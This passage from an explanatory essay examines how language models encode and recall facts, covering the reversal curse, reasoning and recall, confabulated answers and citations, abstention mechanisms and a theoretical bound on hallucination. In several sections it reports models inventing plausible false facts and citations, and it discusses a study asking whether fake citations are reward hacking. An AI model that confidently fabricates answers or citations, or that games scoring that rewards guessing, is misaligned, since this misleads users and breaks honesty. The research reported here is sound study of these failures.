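- Two give the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the answer. In one, the model continues the passage, and in the other, a question replaces the last sentence.
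- Four leave out the passage. Two are wordings of the direct question (who was the bassist?), and two are wordings of the reverse question (which band did Paterson form?).
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the questions without the passage.

The models answered every question eight times, and the grade for a question *q* is

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

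A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the passage. It counts as known if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions without the passage or answer options. The researchers tested knowledge with and without reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. They tested encoding only without reasoning, because a model that reasons might work out an answer it had not stored.

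They tested 13 models, including these five:

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts even though they had encoded them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of such facts. Size helped with encoding more than with recall. From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, but the share that the model had encoded and could not recall even with reasoning rose from 13% to 32%.

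Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes just one of two questions, but counts as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which shrinks this effect. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which have the same answers as the encoding questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so by this measure it failed to recall 17% of them, about half the share under the full definition.

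Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second.

### Hard to reach or only partly stored

Calderon and colleagues conclude that frontier models store nearly all of these facts and mainly have trouble accessing them. But a model might also succeed because the passage narrows down the answer. Suppose the bare question leaves 1,024 equally likely bassists and the passage leaves 16. Identifying the right one takes ten bits of information without the passage and four with it. A model that stores only five bits about Paterson would then pass the encoding test but fail the ordinary question. The passage would supply information the model never stored, so the recall would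 be partly reconstruction.

To exclude answers that were easy to guess, the researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose the answers and then check them with three further prompts. These checks eliminated almost two thirds of the candidates. The instructions rule out "South Africa" as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg, but they allow "Vincent Price" as the horror actor who speaks on Michael Jackson's "Thriller", which a model could narrow down considerably if it knew some famous horror actors. The researchers don't report how often a model would guess the answers without having learned the facts. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't give most answers away to every model, but a larger model also knows more names to guess from.

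An experiment with invented people avoids this problem. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on biographies of 10,000 people, each with six randomly chosen details in a fixed order. They then trained it on questions about half of them and tested it on questions about the other half. It answered only 35.9% correctly, although it could still complete more than 97% of the details in the biographies. When they mixed the biographies and questions from the start of training, the model answered 74.7% correctly.

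Because the details were random, the passage could prompt recall but could not narrow down the answer as "horror actor" does. The weights must have held almost all the information, even though the ordinary question usually failed to bring it out. So a network can store a fact in full and be unable to recall it, though this doesn't show how many of the failures on WikiProfile happen this way.

The model seems to have used the whole preceding text as its cue, not just the person's name. When the questions came after the biographies, accuracy was 79% for the birth date (the first detail) and 16% for the employer (the fifth). The researchers also trained linear readouts to predict the first token of a person's job from the model's internal vectors. The accuracy of a readout trained on questions differed greatly between questions and full biographies, but the difference shrank to less than ten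 percentage points when the biography contained only the sentence about the job. The difficulty therefore came mostly from the long text before the detail, and much less from the change from statement to question.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail when a question reverses the order in which it learned a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Across 1,000 celebrities, it named a parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Training to protect people's privacy may have led GPT-4 to withhold some answers, but the researchers found the same asymmetry in Llama models without that training.

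They also taught models about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

The small matrix that stored German for Merkel and French for Deneuve has the same limitation. Multiplying it by Merkel's cue gives German, but identifying Merkel from the code for German would require using the matrix in the other direction:

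$$W^\top g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = (1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1)$$

This is twice Merkel's cue, so the weights contain enough information to identify her, but a network that only multiplies by *W* can't use that information. The 1982 Hopfield network doesn't have this problem, because its weights are the same in both directions.

A language model trained to predict the next word in sentences that put a name before a description learns to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested training methods that hide part of a sentence and have the model restore it. With one such method, a model correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the names, accuracy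 fell to zero. The model's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that it stored them separately. The researchers acknowledge that a more complicated, nonlinear link between the two could exist.

Training data can greatly affect how well a model recalls facts in reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports almost equal accuracy in both directions when training includes facts in both orders, and attributes the reversal curse to word order rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues changed the training data in another way and raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%.

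Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as a problem with accessing facts. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts when asked in reverse, fewer than when asked directly. But on multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was easier than the direct one for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have the association in both directions.

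But the answer options also supply the missing cue. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can recall the band's bassist, in the direction it learned, and check whether he is the person in the question. Choosing among four options also requires at most two bits of information, far fewer than naming a band. Tulving and Pearlstone warned that recognition tests are only partly relevant to whether someone has stored enough to reproduce an item. The multiple-choice results are therefore compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model needs a second entry to answer in reverse.

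### Recognised but not stated

Models often recognise answers they can't state. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models 150 invented facts, including that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right ones. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

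The researchers also changed the answer to a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then stated the new answer, but when asked to check each answer separately, they accepted both. The old fact had left a trace that no longer affected their replies to ordinary questions. The trace may have been too weak to produce the answer, much as Hopfield's overloaded network could recognise stored patterns that it could not recall.

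Other researchers look for unstated knowledge in a model's activations. According to *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by Gekhman and others found that a model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it in many attempts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a different prompt might bring out some of this hidden knowledge. Like a multiple-choice test, a classifier that uses activations to judge answers supplied by researchers can show that a model has information about the right answer, but not that the model has enough to produce it.

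### Why reasoning helps recall

Reasoning helps with problems that have several steps, but it is less clear why it should help a model recall a single fact, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, and the text may include facts about the band's early days that act as cues. The model may instead infer the answer from knowing that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk booked new bands.

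Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of added computation by replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated until it matched the original reasoning in length. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. On a second set of questions, about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence once helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

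With its normal reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so meaningless text provided most of the improvement for a single answer. Normal reasoning had a clearer advantage when the model had up to 100 attempts at each question and only one had to be right.

Researchers tested the effect of cues by extracting the facts from the model's reasoning, removing any statement that gave away the answer, and supplying the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts helped the model more than filler of the same length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave one wrong name without reasoning and another with filler. It correctly answered Birendra when given the facts it had recalled about the earlier kings. The names of nine kings don't imply the name of the tenth, so the model must have retained some link to him, and the list was a better cue for recalling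 his name than the question alone.

The evidence that inference plays a small part is weaker. On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning did not help more with complex questions than with simple ones, but only about a tenth of the questions required several steps. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded, and a much larger share of those that were encoded but not directly known. They regard this as evidence that reasoning improves access to stored facts. But encoded facts also tend to be more widely known, and a model is likely to know more related facts from which to infer them.

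Reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine percentage points to two. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that models often list possible answers while reasoning. A model that cannot recall Bobby Paterson's band from his name could list Scottish bands and check the bassist of each, using only the direction it has learned. This search would reconstruct the reverse fact from facts stored in the forward direction.

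False intermediate facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained among attempts at the same question.

Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers could teach them to recall more. They point out that this reasoning need not be logical or even understandable to people, as long as it helps the model recall the fact.

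When a model reasons without outside sources, any information it adds to the question must come from its weights. If it recovers an answer this way, its weights held enough information to produce it, but that information could be a trace of the fact itself or related facts that the model used to work it out. Repeating these experiments with invented people whose details are random would distinguish between these possibilities.

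## False answers as a product of recall

A model that can't recall a fact could say so instead of guessing, just as a database reports that it has no matching record. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

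If recall is retrieval, a fact is either stored or missing. A model should be able to detect when a fact is missing and decline to answer, and most errors should come from a wrong record or from reading the wrong one. If recall is reconstruction, a model with little information about Kalai can still produce a date from what it has learned about birthdays in general. Errors should then be plausible, gradually become more common as information gets scarcer, and mix details from related items, as the spurious states of a Hopfield network do.

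Both predictions can be true of the same system. A model could look for an item, fail to find it and then guess. A model that reconstructs its answers could also have a separate check on how much information it has.

### References that get worse gradually

In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked 8,913 references against scholarly databases. Each reference's score was the accuracy of its details, rated from 0 to 1, multiplied by a score for its relevance. The service's ratings matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time, and it never accepted a reference they had judged fake. One of the researchers co-founded the service, so the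 team excluded his ratings from this comparison.

For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, quality followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *P* is the number of weights in billions and *S* is the number of published works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The formula gives these values:

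| Weights | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The curve explains 60% of the variation in quality across combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%.

Many wrong references were partly right. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights gave fully correct references 30%, 63% and 72% of the time, and models of all three sizes sometimes cited a real paper but got details wrong, such as the year or a co-author. The smallest models mostly filled in templates. Eight of the nine political science references from a model with a billion weights were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another model used "Smith" as a first author's surname in all 24 topics.

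These errors are plausible and vary in degree, as expected if models reconstruct references. However, the prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, which gave the models little opportunity to decline, and only one of the 912 requests led to a refusal. The experiment therefore shows what models produce when they lack a reference, but not whether they could have detected that they lacked it.

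### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by superposition, the overlaying of many items on the same dimensions. As in the matrix memories of the 1970s, items whose vectors overlap interfere with one another. Two random vectors of length one in *N* dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.05 for 400. A larger model has more dimensions and so less interference, while repeating an item often in training strengthens its own contribution, the signal. On this account, a model recalls an item when the item's signal exceeds the interference.

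The researchers caution that their data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others. The account assumes three mathematical relationships that they could not test separately, and they chose the sigmoid partly because it keeps scores between 0 and 1. They also didn't control how often each topic appeared in training. The average could be smooth even if each reference were stored either whole or not at all, as long as larger models stored more of them. The partly wrong references are better evidence of incomplete traces, although a model could also store a title and a year separately and lose only one.

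Other work links recall to frequency. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites analyses of compression that explain why a model with limited capacity may favour frequent facts over rare ones. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that stated a false capital for a country and then asked for its capital. Seventeen models gave the memorised answer clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries, but frequency made no difference in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These two models may have trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned countries well, or the researchers' measure of frequency may not match the training data.

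### Common facts that displace rare ones

Related facts can also bias an answer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The paper calls this overshadowing, because "North Korea" influenced the answer much more than "singer" did.

To study it, they trained models from scratch on artificial data in which every statement counted as true. Common and rare statements shared some of their words but had different answers. The researchers then measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer to the common prompt:

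$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

If these probabilities were 0.45 and 0.9, *R* would be 0.5. *R* rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the more common kind of statement to the less common kind, so each tenfold increase in the ratio added about the same amount to *R*. *R* also rose when the shared words made up more of the prompt.

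The training data contained no false statement that could explain the error. The small matrix memory made a similar error when Merkel's cue produced French after the matrix had stored enough French speakers with similar cues. But overshadowing is weaker evidence for reconstruction than it seems. The false statement combines parts of two true ones, but its answer is the whole answer to the common prompt, so a lookup that matched most of the cue and read the neighbouring record would make the same mistake.

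Zhang and colleagues also found that *R* was higher in larger models, whereas the larger models in the reference experiment made fewer errors. Both results can hold, because a larger model may recall more facts overall and still favour the common one when two facts compete. Neither team measured both effects in the same models.

### A gate for unfamiliar names

Other experiments suggest that models can detect some of what they don't know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find two directions in the activations, one active mostly for known items and the other mostly for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first,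 while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

They then changed these activations while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown items. The model declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the "unknown" direction, and much less often when they removed that direction from the weights. Strengthening the "known" direction led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The "unknown" direction also weakened the attention heads that normally extract a subject's attributes, so it interferes with recall as well as with the decision to answer.

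Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A group of features that leads the model to decline to answer questions is active by default. Features that respond to familiar people or subjects suppress this group and let the model answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined because the name was unfamiliar. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar people or subjects, it named a seemingly random sport.

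This gate can also fail without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for familiar people, which suppressed the tendency to decline. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, Claude declined. It had apparently recognised Karpathy, been unable to recall any of his papers, and chosen one that fitted his field.

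The gate supports part of the retrieval view, since the model has a signal that information may be missing. But the signal mainly reflects whether the subject is familiar, not whether the model has stored the particular fact. Once the gate is open, the false answer looks like reconstruction from general knowledge. The mechanism is only partly understood. In Claude, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than normal activity.

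Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a more general decision about whether to answer. For ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, they compared the score of the strongest token that would begin an answer with that of the strongest token that would begin a reply such as "I don't know":

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive Δ favours answering. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers tended to promote an answer. Those in later layers promoted abstention but were often too weak to reverse the decision.

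Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models fail to control their answers rather than lack knowledge. However, the questions were unanswerable because they had no definite answer or because a supplied text didn't contain it. A model might recognise this from the question or the text, which would not show that it can detect when a particular birthday is missing from its weights.

### Why facts that appear once matter

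A statistical argument predicts false answers without any assumptions about how a network recalls facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived a minimum rate of false statements for models that predict text well. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know".

They start with the simpler task of telling valid statements from errors. Any language model can do this if one counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Suppose the model misclassifies a share *e* of a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. The rate at which it generates errors is then at least

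$$2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of plausible valid statements to plausible false ones. The term *δ* measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements it would count as valid and the share of real text those statements make up. If a model has no information about people's birthdays, it classifies statements about them at close to chance, so *e* is near one half. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so such a model, if well calibrated, will nearly always generate a wrong date.

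How many birthdays are missing depends on the training data. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates how much probability belongs to things that have not yet appeared. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once, the model will probably encounter many questions about birthdays it has never seen. The theorem for such arbitrary facts states that, with at least 99% probability,

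$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* = 0.2, *m* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, the error rate is at least about 18%, minus any miscalibration. The facts that appear once don't cause the errors. A model may recall all of them, but their number indicates how many other facts are missing.

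The theorem applies to any learning algorithm. A program that stored each birthday as a separate record would have the same limit if it had to give calibrated probabilities for birthdays it had not stored. The argument explains why a model trained to predict text will guess at facts it has not learned, but it does not show whether correct answers come from retrieval or reconstruction.

It also does not make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer what those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else, without making anything up. Such a system would be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text.

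### Why models keep guessing

Training after the prediction stage could teach a model to decline to answer, but many tests reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined were scored this way.

They propose telling models the penalty for a wrong answer. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$ points. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the same guess would now lose 1.8 points on average.

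*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, and its response was counted as an abstention if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but lowered the share of questions they answered correctly, so ordinary scoring would discourage developers from using this method. Stating the scoring rule and giving credit for abstaining can remove that disadvantage.

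A later experiment supports the idea that missing knowledge is not the only cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models before and after the later stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of made-up citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in the fully trained models but not in the base models. Each model's weights were the same with and without the request, so the request must have affected how the model used its knowledge.

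The theorem concerns errors in generated statements, not how often a model offers a citation, so the base models' low rate does not contradict it. The experiment also does not prove that rewards caused the increase. Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be largest where conditions most encouraged made-up citations, but found no such pattern. The trained models may just have been better at following an instruction to supply citations.

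### What "confabulation" means

Doctors use "hallucination" to mean perceiving something that is not there, which poorly describes a language model giving a wrong birthday. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) recommends choosing the metaphor more carefully. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, says that clinicians will better recognise such errors as confabulations.

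*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes confabulations in people as false memories that fill gaps, most often in severe memory disorders such as dementia and Korsakoff's syndrome. Patients usually believe these memories and do not intend to deceive anyone. The article links confabulation to failures in identifying where a memory came from, placing it in time or checking whether it is plausible. Claude's answer about Karpathy fits this description quite well, because the model filled a gap with something plausible and the check that might have stopped it did not work.

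But a patient who confabulates has lost some ability to remember or to check memories, while a model may never have learned the fact and may be doing what its training rewarded. Patients also confabulate about their own lives and consciously believe what they say. A model's false answer about someone's birthday is not evidence of an autobiographical memory or a belief.

Researchers also disagree about which errors count as confabulation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they can change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to choose tokens. The three birthdays for Kalai fit this definition. If a model always named Kim Jong Un as a singer, that error would not fit, though the model might still be filling a gap in its knowledge.

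In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, Michaelian objects to definitions of confabulation that require a false answer, because the same process can also produce a true one. By this reasoning, a model that guesses Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from her name confabulates even if it correctly says Sweden. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues likewise distinguished confabulation from memory by how the weights came to support a pattern, not by whether the pattern was accurate. Using the word only for false answers is convenient when counting errors, but it excludes correct answers that may come from the same process.

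### Remedies

If models can detect missing items, the natural remedy is to make them act on that signal. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the components involved in the decision to answer, and it decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default. Other methods reward a model for declining to answer. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a way to encourage declining without changing the model's weights. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards "I don't know" during training, and reports that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

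If errors come from weak or competing traces, strengthening the right trace makes more sense. Smith and colleagues expect better training data to help most with facts that a model can almost recall. To counter overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues hide parts of the prompt to find words that have too little influence on the answer, then increase their influence. This improved accuracy on their own test by 27.9%, which suggests that the models had encoded at least some of the rare facts.

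Comparing several answers can help under either view, because a model that hasn't stored a person's birthday may give a different date each time. But this will miss errors that the model repeats, which overshadowing can produce. For very rare topics, Smith and colleagues recommend giving the model documents to consult. Making models larger instead would be expensive, since their formula implies that a score of 0.9 on questions about preventing rural school dropout would require tens of trillions of weights.

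## Whether the distinction holds for compressed, distributed memory

One remedy for false answers is to strengthen a weak trace, which assumes that the network has a trace of that particular fact. There are three arguments that this assumption makes little sense for a network that compresses many facts into the same weights, and that the distinction between retrieval and reconstruction therefore does not hold. The first is that such a network contains no items to retrieve. The second is that the same calculation can be described as recalling or as combining. The third is that storage is a matter of degree and depends on what one already knows.

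### No copy in the weights

The argument from missing items has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Retrieval needs an item that exists between uses.
2. When many items share the same weights, no part of the weights is the item.
3. So a network with such weights retrieves nothing.

The second premise comes from Hinton and colleagues, who held in 1986 that a pattern exists nowhere in the network while it is inactive.

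The first premise is too strict if it means a copy of the item must exist. An archive with a shared dictionary stores a letter as a list of pointers to phrases that other letters also use. Unpacking the archive retrieves the letter, even though the archive held no copy of it. If the premise requires only a lasting state specific to the item, the archive meets it, because the list of pointers belongs to that letter alone. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, since weights could contain such a state without containing the item.

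Even if superposed weights have nothing like a list of pointers, they could still support retrieval. Suppose a device has to remember the numbers 7 and 3, and stores only their sum, 10, and their difference, 4. Both stored numbers depend on both originals, but the device can still recover 7 exactly by adding the stored numbers and halving the result. Someone can even change the 7 to a 9 without affecting the 3, by replacing 10 and 4 with 12 and 6. The 7 therefore passes all four tests of retrieval, although no part of the store holds it alone.

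The example works because the same rule recovers the numbers from every pair. If any rule were allowed, one could "recover" 7 from any store with a rule that ignores the store and outputs 7, but the 7 would then be in the rule. A claim that weights contain a fact must therefore specify a rule for reading them. In a language model, the fixed part of the rule is the architecture, which contains no information about Angela Merkel, so anything specific to her must come from the weights or the prompt.

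A second objection is that single facts can be edited successfully. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes how Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Shared weights can therefore hold a state specific to one fact, although a successful edit is weak evidence about how they held the original fact.

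Hinton and colleagues presented distributed representations as a way of implementing more abstract schemes, such as networks of linked concepts. They thought it reasonable to treat content-addressable memory as a basic operation at the more abstract level, and did not want to give up talking about stored items.

The argument succeeds for some outputs. In McClelland and Rumelhart's simulation, the network never learned the prototype dog as an item, so it had no trace of it to read out. But this is a fact about how the network came to produce the prototype, and it doesn't follow from the sharing of weights, because the same network also recalled Rover, a dog it had learned.

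### One calculation, two descriptions

Beckmann contrasts two operations on features, which are directions in a network's activations that stand for properties. In feature combination, many input features jointly produce one output feature, as when an image network detects a circle from pieces of edge. In feature recall, one input feature calls up whatever the weights associate with it. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, a circle might call up 0, 6, 8 and 9, which usually contain one.

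As his two formulas for a matrix multiplication show, the same calculation fits both descriptions. Take the input (2, 1) and the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Read as recall, each input feature scales its own stored row, and the results add up:

$$2\,(3,\ 1) + 1\,(0,\ 2) = (6,\ 2) + (0,\ 2) = (6,\ 4)$$

Read as combination, each output adds up what it receives from both inputs:

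$$(2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 0,\ \ 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2) = (6,\ 4)$$

Concluding from this that there is no real distinction requires a further premise, that two descriptions with the same result can't differ in correctness. That premise would rule out retrieval everywhere, even in an embedding table, where nobody doubts that there are rows to look up. The input (1, 0) gives the output (3, 1), exactly the first row, which is how an embedding table looks up a token. This lookup also fits the other description, since the first output is 1 · 3 + 0 · 0.

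The four tests also depend on facts that the arithmetic doesn't determine, such as how a network came to have its matrix. Two networks could have acquired the same matrix in different ways. So the equivalence shows only that one can't identify retrieval from a single multiplication.

Beckmann considers accepting that the two descriptions are just useful ways of understanding a network. He also sketches a measure that might separate them, the connectivity ratio. For output feature *k*, it is the largest weight from any input feature divided by the sum of all of them, ignoring signs:

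$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

The ratio is near 1 when one input accounts for most of the output, which suggests recall, and near 0 when many inputs contribute, which suggests combination. In the matrix above, the first output has a ratio of 3/3 = 1 and the second has a ratio of 2/3, or about 0.67.

Beckmann has not tested the measure on a trained network. He proposes checking whether high ratios coincide with recognisable associations, and whether the ratios of many outputs form two separate clusters. Two clusters would support a sharp boundary between retrieval and reconstruction.

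As it stands, the ratio is too low for an obvious case of recall. Suppose 1,000 basketball players each have a feature, and each feature has the same weight to "plays basketball". The ratio for that output is 0.001, the minimum for 1,000 inputs, even though a question about Michael Jordan, Beckmann's example of recall, activates only one of those features. The ratio can also be high when there is nothing to recall. For example, a layer that copies its input scores 1 for every output.

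The ratio also depends on how one divides the activations into features. If one describes the two inputs by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the weights to the first output change from 3 and 0 to about 2.12 and 2.12. That output's ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, although the network still does the same thing. Beckmann says that the ratio should apply to features and not to individual units, which usually mix several features, so researchers would first have to decompose the activations. Different decomposition methods could then give different ratios.

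He also mentions a variant that multiplies each weight by the input's actual activation. This solves the basketball problem, because the ratio is 1 when Jordan is the only active player. In the small matrix, the input (2, 1) contributes 2 and 2 to the second output, for a ratio of 0.5, while the input (0, 1) contributes 0 and 2, for a ratio of 1. So a network can use the same weights to combine in one run and to recall in another. This variant is more promising because retrieval is a way of producing a particular answer, and one network can produce different answers in different ways.

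Even so, it would measure only how many inputs matter at one step. It can't show whether the network learned the association from the fact in question, and Beckmann points out that recalled associations can be false. It could also miss retrieval that takes several steps, as in the Colosseum prompt, where several attention heads contribute to the score for "Italy".

### Storage by the bit

The third argument starts from the measure of memorisation that compares how many bits it takes to describe an item with and without the model:

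1. A network stores an item to the extent that its weights shorten the item's description.
2. The saving comes in degrees, and it depends on a baseline, meaning the knowledge one has before consulting the weights.
3. So there is no fact about whether the network stores an item, and none about whether it retrieves one.

Researchers who use such measures don't draw this conclusion, but it is a natural worry. The table shows how many bits a network can save on three items if it gives each with certainty. The figures for nationality are invented.

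| Item | Baseline with little knowledge | Baseline with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A random seven-digit phone number | 23.3 bits | 23.3 bits |
| A woman's Swedish nationality | 6 bits, if 64 nationalities are equally likely | 0.3 bits, if her surname makes Swedish 80% likely |
| The first 100 digits of pi | 332 bits | About 0 bits, with a program that computes pi |

For the phone number, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because general knowledge doesn't help predict it. A network can still store only part of the number. If it has kept only the first four digits, for example, it has saved 13.3 bits and has to guess the rest. The distinction between retrieval and reconstruction holds even then, just as reading the remaining digits of a half-erased number on a whiteboard differs from making up the missing ones.

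The figure for the woman's nationality depends on the baseline, but the question determines which baseline to use. If the question is what a network learned about this woman, the baseline is a network trained without information about her. That network would still have learned about Swedish surnames, so the right figure is 0.3 bits. The comparison isn't perfectly definite, because one has to decide whether a biography of her brother counts as information about her. This leaves some cases unclear but doesn't make every case arbitrary.

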